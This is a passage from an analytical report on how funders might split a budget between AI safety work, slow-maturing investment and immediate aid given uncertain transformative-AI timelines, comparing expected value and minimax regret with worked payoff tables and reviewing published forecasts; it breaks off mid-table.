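# Dividing resources between causes when the arrival date of transformative AI is unknown: expected value, minimax regret and robust decision methods

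## Why the arrival date matters to how a budget is divided

Foundations, governments and private donors who want to do the most good have to divide limited money between causes such as global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. Many researchers expect artificial intelligence to change the world profoundly, but their estimates of when differ by decades. The date matters because some spending does the most good if the change comes around 2030, while other spending is useful only if it comes much later, say around 2070. Funders have to commit this year's budget without knowing which date is closer to the truth.

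Waiting to learn the arrival date before dividing the budget probably won't work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are about to happen, and that only the crudest responses will be left by then. Ord also warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if there will be no eruption, even though that is the more likely outcome.

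### What counts as transformative AI

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that causes a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered this definition imagined far too small a change. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. By these measures, the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than any change after the Black Death or the two world wars.

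The comparison conveys the scale but is hard to apply to any particular system. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would mean for AI that outperforms people in many jobs to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ord's threshold is somewhat easier to plan around. It is the point where AI has changed civilisation, for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress, making half of all people permanently unemployable, or becoming able to take over from humanity if its goals were bad. Ord chose this point because it is a deadline for many plans, and those that mature afterwards will probably be seriously disrupted.

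From here on, this report uses "transformative AI" in Ord's sense, and "arrival date" means the year it appears. Forecasters often use other thresholds, such as the automation of all remote work, so two forecasters who give different years don't necessarily disagree.

### What the date does to each cause

AI safety work, meaning research and policy intended to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, can come too late or too early. A programme that needs two years to hire staff and three more to produce results is too late if transformative AI arrives in 2030, and may be premature if it arrives in 2070. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called the problem of working too early nearsightedness. People who work on a distant threat can't see clearly what form it will take, so they may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach to it, or do slowly by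 hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

That essay shows how an expected arrival date can shape an allocation. Ord used a survey whose median respondent expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, about 25 years away. He advised spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting people, and leaving most of the specific research for later. Someone who had expected AI in 2020 could hardly have given the same advice. Ord tentatively made an exception for research whose stages must be done in order, because extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start.

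Premature work isn't always wasted. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that safety work aimed at an early arrival also builds up a community of researchers, who can turn to other problems if AI comes later than expected. How much value remains depends on the type of work. A detailed plan for applying today's safety techniques at today's leading companies will lose much of its value if both the techniques and the companies have changed by 2070. Trained researchers may remain more useful, at least for a couple of decades.

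Slow projects face a different risk, that transformative AI will arrive before they have had their effect. Ord's example in *Broad Timelines* is a book, which takes about five years from planning to readers acting on it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline, a smaller loss than Ord had once assumed. If the chance were 60%, the book would keep only 40%. It could still be the best choice, because a person's best project is often several times better than their second best. Founding a research field or rising through the ranks of a government takes longer and so loses more, but the possible gains are also larger.

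The calculation assumes that a project is worth nothing if AI arrives before it is finished. That seems roughly right for a book about how to prepare for AI, but it may be badly wrong for saved money. One argument in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, an online discussion about when donors should give, is that returns on capital could rise sharply after AI arrives, just as large numbers of people lose their work. A donor who had saved would then have more money to give, and there would be more people who need help. So "slow" covers at least two kinds of spending, and an early arrival could make one less valuable and the other more valuable.

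Immediate aid is the least sensitive of the three to the arrival date, because it doesn't have to last until some later date to work. A bed net that prevents a death from malaria in 2027 prevents it whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or in 2070. The date still matters somewhat, since the child who survives will live most of their life after 2030, and an early arrival could make those years much better or cut them short.

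Matching spending to the expected arrival date appears to make a fairly large difference even within a single cause. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) modelled a funder of work on AI risk who is nearly certain of one forecast, then switches to another and adjusts the spending schedule. With Cook's best-guess inputs, switching from a medium-term forecast to a short-term one raised the value of the funder's spending by 40%, and the opposite switch raised it by 20%.

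### States, options and payoffs

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) briefly sets out decision theory's standard way of describing such problems. The decision-maker has a list of options, which here are ways to spend the money. States are ways the world might turn out that the decision-maker doesn't choose, which here are arrival dates. Each option has a payoff in each state, which is the good it does in that state, measured in a common unit.

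Suppose a funder can make one grant, either to a new research institute that will need ten years to become useful or to a charity that gives cash to poor households. The payoffs below are invented.

| Option | AI arrives in 2030 | AI arrives in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Research institute | 0 | 10 |
| Cash transfers | 4 | 4 |

The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probability of each state. If p is the probability of the early date, the institute's expected value is p × 0 + (1 − p) × 10, and that of the cash transfers is 4 whatever p is. A funder who thinks the two dates equally likely gets 5 for the institute and 4 for cash, and should fund the institute. If the funder's estimate of p rises to 70%, the institute's expected value drops to 3 and the funder should fund cash instead, even though the payoffs in each state are the same.

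Some choices don't need a forecast because one option dominates the other, meaning it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that decision-makers should discard dominated options. Neither grant in the table dominates the other. Dominitz and Manski say there is no single best way to choose among undominated options, only reasonable ways.

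The list of states matters as much as the probabilities. If the funder had listed only 2030, cash would have dominated the institute, 4 against 0, and the funder would have ruled out the institute before considering probabilities. Dominitz and Manski describe the general form of this error, in which a list of states that is too short makes good options look dominated. Making the list too long keeps options that the available evidence is enough to rule out. A real decision would need more than two dates, including the years in between and probably "never", but two are enough to show where the methods for choosing give different answers.

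### From risk to deep uncertainty

The expected values above needed a number for p, and people have long disputed whether anyone can justify such a number. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, as an insurer does with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the odds, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. The arrival of transformative AI looks like uncertainty in this sense, since its nearest precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, a sample of only two.

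Knight's next step, which gets less attention, partly undercuts the distinction between risk and uncertainty. He wrote that the distinction makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at issue, because people turn their opinion into a fraction and act on it as they would on any other probability. Ord does more or less this with the book. *Broad Timelines* calls the arrival date deeply uncertain, but it uses the 1 in 5 in the calculation just as it would use an insurer's figure.

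*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces how the statistician Abraham Wald recast statistics between 1939 and 1950 as a theory of what to do when the facts are incomplete. Wald held that a prior probability for each state often doesn't exist or isn't known. For those cases he proposed minimising the largest expected loss, as though the decision were a game against Nature. He conceded that Nature hardly wants anyone to lose, but suggested that since Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

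Leonard Savage, who had worked with Wald during the war, reviewed Wald's 1950 book and explained the theory in everyday language, using the decision whether to carry an umbrella as the example. Savage thought it too pessimistic to look only at the worst outcome, so he measured an act's loss in each state as the gap between what it earns and the most that any act could have earned. Later writers call this gap regret. In 1954 Savage argued that a person whose choices are consistent in certain ways already acts on personal probabilities, and so is never completely ignorant of the odds. Most economists came to treat this as the definition of rational choice, although Giocoli describes Savage's 1954 book as a failure by Savage's own standard, since it was supposed to rebuild existing statistical methods on the new foundation and couldn't.

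For a foundation, the most useful part of this history may be an argument from Savage's review. An individual can always use their own beliefs, but a group that has to act together must first settle whose beliefs to use. Savage suggested that if the group has no reason to prefer one member's beliefs over another's, it needs a rule that doesn't rely on anyone's beliefs. Trustees whose forecasts lie decades apart are in this position. They could also blend their forecasts into one, and Ord says one could do a lot worse than blending the published forecasts of three well-known experts. But the trustees would still have to agree on how much weight to give each forecast.

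Deep uncertainty means that people don't know, or can't agree on, which model, probabilities or values to use. Dominitz and Manski use the term more narrowly, as a synonym for Knightian uncertainty and for what Daniel Ellsberg called ambiguity in 1961, where the possible states are listed but have no probabilities attached. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) stresses that some of this uncertainty may be impossible to resolve, and draws on the field of decision-making under deep uncertainty.

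Six approaches to the funder's choice differ mainly in what the funder has to supply:

- To use expected value, the funder needs one probability for each arrival date, and then takes the option with the highest average payoff.
- Maximin needs payoffs but no probabilities: the funder finds the worst payoff of each option and takes the option whose worst is highest.
- Under minimax regret, the funder again does without probabilities, works out how far each option falls short of the best available one at each date, and takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.
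- For an info-gap analysis, the funder states a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, and looks for the option that can still deliver that result when the estimate is furthest off.
- A funder who works with a credal set writes down all the probability distributions that fit the evidence, instead of a single one, and compares the options under every one of them.
- Robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND, calls for a computer model and some candidate strategies, which analysts run through many simulated futures to find out where each one fails and then repair it.

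### Two simplifications

The worked examples that follow treat arrival as a single date, but real arrival will be less sharply defined. Ord compares it to hikers climbing into a cloud, who are clearly below it at first and clearly inside it later, but can't name the step at which they entered. Even afterwards, people may disagree about the year. Using a single date probably makes an early arrival look worse for slow projects than it would be, because a project that matures two years into a gradual transition might still do some good but would be given no value in the examples.

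The examples also assume that the funder's choice doesn't change the arrival date. This is close to true for a donor choosing between bed nets and a research institute. It is less safe for a large investor in AI companies, whose money may bring the date forward, or for a funder who pays for a campaign to halt AI development. In those cases each option has its own probabilities for the dates. Expected value is fairly easy to adapt, by using a separate p for each option. Regret is harder to adapt, because it compares what different options would have achieved at the same date, and a different choice might have changed the date.

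## What forecasts of the arrival date say and how accurate they have been

The funder needed only p, the probability of an early arrival, to choose between the research institute and cash transfers. At the end of 2026, published sources support values of p from under 10% to about 65%. Much of that spread exists because the figures refer to different milestones.

### The earliest dates

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The post comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The post also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before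 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although the post calls for an industry-wide pause.

The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

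They then projected the date in several ways and got answers from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. At 1.3 times, the same arithmetic gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

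The group's dates have moved in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward the forecasts for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the summer the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again, and made clear that they now describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group's model gave a 70% chance of the automated coder arriving by January 2030, but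 Brendan Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figure to 60%. A funder who had copied the group's latest median each time would have moved their own date two or three years later and then about as far back, within little more than a year.

Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, but they define it differently. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected "full AGI", which could also produce new scientific theories, three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. His 50% is therefore not a forecast that AI will have transformed the world by 2030. Demis Hassabis uses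 a stricter definition, human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

### Later and broader forecasts

Larger groups of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records of predicting events, mostly in politics. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

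A funder needs unconditional probabilities. Multiplying the conditional ones by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in the 2050s or early 2060s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The panel's definition is so strict that AI could change the world a great deal before meeting it. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that this has happened.

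Toby Ord's distribution is for transformative AI in the sense used here. Forethought published it in 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for expert-beating AI was still 2030. Ord's median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow range and the forecasters themselves are unsure. Kokotajlo's distribution at that time peaked in 2028, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050.

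### How far the milestone moves the date

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecasts depended heavily on the question. They gave a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than researchers had forecast in 2022. Their median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116.

Much of this 69-year gap is probably a framing effect, meaning that people gave different answers because the question was worded differently. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They explain part of the gap by the fact that automating labour takes economic deployment as well as capability. That can't be the whole explanation, because the survey asked when occupations would become fully *automatable*. If machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see why any occupation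 would take another seven decades to become automatable.

In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, was about 2033, but its definition of AGI may be too easy to meet. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the definition requires robotics, which remote office work doesn't need, but doesn't require the ability to complete long projects or produce original scientific insights. A system could therefore meet the definition without being able to do most remote jobs.

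| Forecast | Milestone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody slows development |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | About 20% within five years, 50% by 2038 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
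| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations are fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

### Why nobody can check these forecasts directly

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the predicted events. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Transformative AI will arrive once at most, and it hasn't arrived yet, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting its arrival.

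Even the arrival of transformative AI would give only limited evidence about which forecaster was more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and another gives 10%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 90 to 50, or less than 2 to 1. Either way, the funder gets this evidence only after spending the money.

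Revisions to forecasts give a partial check on their accuracy before the outcome is known. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have made any change they can foresee. Metaculus's median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the researchers' median moved 13 years earlier in a single year. These shifts suggest that the older forecasts were too late, and perhaps that forecasters were slow to correct them. They aren't proof, because one large surprise, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, can move everyone's forecasts in the same direction.

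Older predictions give little reason to trust exact dates. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and Sarma and colleagues quote their conclusion that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the forecast. The dataset was small and the predictions were mostly informal, but two recent forecasts fall in the same range. The researchers who said 2047 in 2023 and the panellists who said 2050 in 2026 both put the date 24 years ahead.

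Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. By "robust" they mean that separate methods agree, and they don't claim the dates are accurate. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and can make the same mistakes, so the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

### The record on shorter questions

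Many forecasts about AI have already come due. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, on AI and other risks, that had answers by mid-2025. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

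*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that those superforecasters also forecast AGI, with a median probability of 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. The question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. By 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel were giving about 40% by 2047, again after multiplying by 80%. The definitions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the 1% is a poor guide for a funder today.

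Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. So were those of Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In August 2025, for example, Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

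The largest error concerned mathematical research. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On a question about software, AI came close to the year-end forecast within weeks. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey.

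Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done fairly well by taking what they predicted for the next six months and expecting it within six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also held up well for such an aggressive scenario. The AI Futures Project estimated in the summer that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also close on several other tests. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. They also underestimated performance on simple computer tasks, forecasting 60% when the result was 72.6%.

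Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly erred by expecting too little. That is not enough reason to move every arrival date earlier, because forecasts about the economy don't show the same error. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Ord's threshold also concerns changes to the world, so someone could underestimate AI's test scores for years and still be right about when changes of that kind begin. The economic forecasts were easier to get right, though, because a forecast of no large change within 18 months is nearly always correct.

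The questions also covered only short periods. A forecaster can do well over one or two years by extending the current trend. Todd partly blames their own early errors on not knowing whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. It did, so people who assumed it would now look accurate, but they would have looked too aggressive if it had faded. An arrival date a decade away depends on whether several trends continue and on how governments and companies respond to them. Applying Todd's rule for company leaders to Hassabis's two to three years gives a range of two to nine years, and an 18-month record doesn't show that the rule works over periods that long. Another reason for caution is that, as Sarma and colleagues note, superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion, although they scored about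 the same on short-term questions.

### Which probabilities of early arrival are defensible

For the worked examples, an early arrival can mean that transformative AI, in Ord's sense, appears by the end of 2031. A probability p of early arrival much below 10% is hard to defend. In 2023, researchers already gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and most forecasts about capabilities since then have turned out too slow. The answers about full automation of labour could give a lower p, but that milestone is far more demanding than Ord's.

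The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues need converting before a funder can use them. Suppose a funder accepts 50% for expert-beating AI before 2028 and guesses that this rises to 75% by the end of 2030. The funder also sees a 30% chance that a deliberate slowdown delays civilisation-scale change past 2031, and an 80% chance that, without a slowdown, such change follows by the end of 2031. Then p is 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 42%. With no chance of a slowdown, p would be 60%. Apart from the 50%, these inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out routes to transformative AI that don't pass through expert-beating AI by 2030. In this example, the funder accepts one of the most aggressive published forecasts and still puts early arrival below even odds.

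A range of about 10% to 50% therefore seems defensible, and a funder who is confident that nobody will slow development could go somewhat higher. Ord's estimate of 20% is within this range, but it came before METR's report and the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which both point towards earlier dates, so a single best guess should now probably be somewhat above 20%.

The right milestone may also differ between programmes in the same budget. A plan to work with human researchers at AI companies could be out of date once AI does their research, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. A health charity has more reason to care about when incomes and medicine change, which could be years later. A single p for both programmes will be wrong for at least one of them.

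How a funder spreads the probability left over after p also matters. Ord gives about 20% to the next five years and 50% to the period up to 2038, so about 30% falls between the end of those five years and 2038. A funder who enters 20% for 2030 and puts the other 80% on 2070 greatly overstates the time slow programmes have under Ord's distribution. An institute that needs ten years to become useful would be ready in 2036, two years before Ord's median.

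## Three programmes and two arrival dates: expected value against minimax regret

Published forecasts give a probability of early arrival between about 10% and 50%. How much this range matters to a funder depends on what the money could achieve. Suppose the funder can spend a fixed budget on urgent AI safety work, such as testing today's AI systems for dangerous behaviour; slow-maturing investment, such as founding a research institute; or immediate aid, such as bed nets or cash.

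The three-programme table gives the good that each programme would do with the whole budget. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Programme | Early arrival (around 2030) | Late arrival (around 2070) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent AI safety work | 100 | 20 |
| Slow-maturing investment | 10 | 80 |
| Immediate aid | 55 | 55 |

Safety work is still worth 20 if AI comes late, because some of the people and methods would remain useful. No programme dominates another, so the funder needs a rule for choosing between them.

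### What expected value recommends

With p as the probability of early arrival, the expected values are:

- Safety: 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p
- Slow investment: 10p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 70p
- Aid: 55

Slow investment has a higher expected value than aid when 80 − 70p > 55, so when p is below 25/70 (about 0.357). Safety beats aid when 20 + 80p > 55, so when p is above 35/80 (0.4375). Between those two values aid has the highest expected value, even though it isn't the best programme at either date.

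Each of the three programmes is therefore the right choice somewhere in the defensible range. A funder who accepts Ord's 20% should put everything into slow investment. At 42%, the figure worked out earlier from the AI Futures Project's forecast, everything should go to aid, and at 50% everything should go to safety. (The table flatters slow investment somewhat, because it leaves out arrival dates in the 2030s and 2040s.)

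The switches are abrupt, but a funder close to one of them loses little expected value by choosing the wrong programme. At p = 0.4, the expected values of safety, slow investment and aid are 52, 52 and 55. The actual results would differ far more, since safety would be worth either 100 or 20, depending on the arrival date.

### Regret and minimax regret

A funder who doesn't trust any value of p can compare the programmes by regret. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) writes w(c, s) for the good that option c does in state s. The regret of c in s is the highest w(d, s) among the available options d, minus w(c, s).

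In the three-programme table the best payoff is 100 if AI arrives early and 80 if it arrives late. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

| Programme | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent AI safety work | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Slow-maturing investment | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Immediate aid | 45 | 25 | 45 |

If the funder can pay for only one programme, aid is the minimax regret choice. Its largest possible regret, or shortfall from the best choice, is 45, compared with 60 for safety and 90 for slow investment.

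Minimax regret differs from expected value only because it depends on the largest regret, regardless of how likely that regret is. As Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, minimising *average* regret leads to the same choice as minimising average cost. The best achievable result at each date is fixed, so the programme with the highest expected value also has the lowest average regret. At p = 0.5, for example, the best achievable average is 90 and safety's expected value is 60, so its average regret is 30, the lowest of the three.

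### Splitting the budget

Most funders can divide their money. We assume for now that half the budget does half the good, and call the share that goes to safety s, with the rest going to aid. Regret is 45(1 − s) at the early date and 60s + 25(1 − s), or 25 + 35s, at the late date. More safety work lowers the early regret and raises the late one, so the maximum regret is lowest where the two are equal, at s = 0.25. With 25% in safety and 75% in aid, the payoffs are 66.25 if AI arrives early and 46.25 if it arrives late, and the regret is 33.75 either way.

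No other split does better, including those that give money to slow investment. If the probability of early arrival is 0.4375, the average regret is 33.75 for both safety and aid, and about 39.4 for slow investment. Every split's average regret lies between these numbers, so it is at least 33.75. A split's largest regret can't be lower than its average, so it is also at least 33.75.

Statisticians call 0.4375 the least favourable prior here, because it is the probability at which not knowing the date reduces the expected payoff most. A funder who could learn the date before choosing would average 0.4375 × 100 + 0.5625 × 80, or 88.75, while one who can't would average at most 55. The difference is 33.75, the same number as before. At p = 0.2 it would be only 18, because slow investment would be the right choice most of the time.

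A funder who follows minimax regret therefore acts like an expected-value maximiser who believes that p is 0.4375. At that probability safety and aid tie at 55, so expected value alone would accept any mixture of the two, and the regret calculation picks the mixture that makes the two regrets equal. The figure of 0.4375 comes entirely from the payoffs and contains no evidence about AI. It falls within the defensible range in this table, but with other payoffs it might not.

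Splitting can lower the largest regret in real decisions too. Manski analyses data on offenders in Utah who received one of two treatments. Treatment A went to 11% of them and succeeded 23% of the time, while treatment B went to 89% and succeeded 41% of the time. If the analyst assumes nothing about how each group would have fared under the other treatment, the largest regret is 0.45 from giving everyone A and 0.55 from giving everyone B. Minimax regret picks A despite its worse record, because so few people received it that it could be much better than it looks. By Manski's formula, if a planner could split the treatments, giving A to 55% of offenders and B to 45% would cut the largest regret to about 0.25.

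### How maximin differs

Maximin picks aid because its worst payoff is 55, compared with 20 for safety and 10 for slow investment. Unlike minimax regret, it still puts the whole budget into aid when the funder can split it. At p = 0.4, safety and slow investment both average 52, so any split that includes either averages less than 55, and its worst payoff must also be below 55. A funder who follows minimax regret moves a quarter of the budget to safety, giving up 8.75 of the guaranteed 55 to gain 11.25 if AI arrives early.

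The choice between these rules matters more when one state is bad whichever programme is funded. Suppose an early arrival also does 60 units of damage that none of the programmes can prevent. The early payoffs become 40 for safety, −50 for slow investment and −5 for aid. The damage lowers every early payoff equally, so neither regret nor the expected-value ranking changes. But if the funder can pay for only one programme, maximin now picks safety, whose worst payoff is 20, over aid, whose worst is −5, even though the damage has nothing to do with what the money achieves. Anderson and Zachary give this as a reason for planners to prefer regret. If a single disaster scenario has high costs whatever they do, planners who consider only the worst cost will give up large gains elsewhere for a tiny improvement in that scenario.

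They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, as in the three-programme table, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the lowest worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, compared with 0.329 for minimax regret. The lowest average possible without knowing the scenario is 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the best achievable result. However, the test favoured minimax regret, because the rule ignores how likely each scenario is and the scenarios here were equally likely.

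Savage objected to maximin's pessimism and also, in a passage that Manski quotes, pointed out that it can make evidence useless. When trial data are used to choose a medical treatment, the maximin choice does not depend on the results. By contrast, with balanced trials, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the best average result.

### Diminishing returns also favour a split

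Because we have assumed constant returns, maximising expected value has so far put the whole budget into one programme, except at exact ties. In practice, a programme usually spends its first money on its best opportunities, so later money achieves less.

Suppose the good a programme does grows with the square root of its funding, so a quarter of the budget achieves half the payoff in the table. If m is a programme's expected payoff with the full budget and x is its share of the budget, its expected payoff is m√x. Extra money then produces good at the rate m/(2√x). In the best split, this rate is the same for every programme, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving money to a programme with a higher rate. So √x is proportional to m, and x is proportional to m².

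At p = 0.6 the expected payoffs are 68 for safety, 38 for slow investment and 55 for aid. Dividing resources in proportion to their squares (4,624, 1,444 and 3,025) gives shares of about 51%, 16% and 33%. This split produces about 95 units on average, against 68 if everything goes to safety. Other probabilities give the following shares.

| Probability of early arrival | Safety | Slow investment | Aid |
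|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 58% | 33% |
| 20% | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| 50% | 42% | 23% | 35% |
| 60% | 51% | 16% | 33% |

The split between safety and slow investment still depends heavily on the forecast, while aid gets about a third throughout. With constant returns, the same change in p from 10% to 60% would have moved the entire budget from slow investment to safety.

Square-root returns also change the minimax-regret split. It funds all three programmes, with about 40% for safety, 25% for slow investment and 35% for aid. The largest regret is about 14, compared with best achievable payoffs of about 115 for an early arrival and 99 for a late one. The least favourable prior rises to about 48%, so an expected-value funder who believes p is 50% would choose almost the same split. The two rules still give different splits for a funder who believes p is 10% or 20%.

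A funder can therefore justify diversifying without giving up probabilities. The argument is stronger for funders who supply more of a field's money. A foundation that supplies half of it will see returns fall as it gives more, but a donor who supplies a thousandth will hardly affect them, and on expected value should still give to whichever programme does the most with the next dollar.

### When an unfunded option changes the choice

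Under minimax regret, the choice between two programmes can depend on a third that gets no money. If slow investment were removed from the three-programme table, the best late payoff would be aid's 55, and safety's late regret would be 35. Aid's early regret would still be 45, so the funder would choose safety. Including slow investment raises the best late payoff to 80, which adds 25 to the late regret of both other programmes. Safety's largest regret is then 60, so the funder chooses aid instead and gives slow investment nothing.

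Allowing splits doesn't solve the problem. With only safety and aid available, the best split under minimax regret is about 56% safety and 44% aid. Adding slow investment changes the split to 25% safety and 75% aid, even though slow investment gets nothing. This can't happen with expected value, because the average payoffs of safety and aid don't depend on what else is available.

The condition that fails here is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option shouldn't change the choice unless the funder chooses the new option. A more dramatic failure follows if someone proposes a fourth programme, a fund that stays locked for decades and yields 0 if AI arrives early and 150 if it arrives late.

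| Programme | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent AI safety work | 0 | 130 | 130 |
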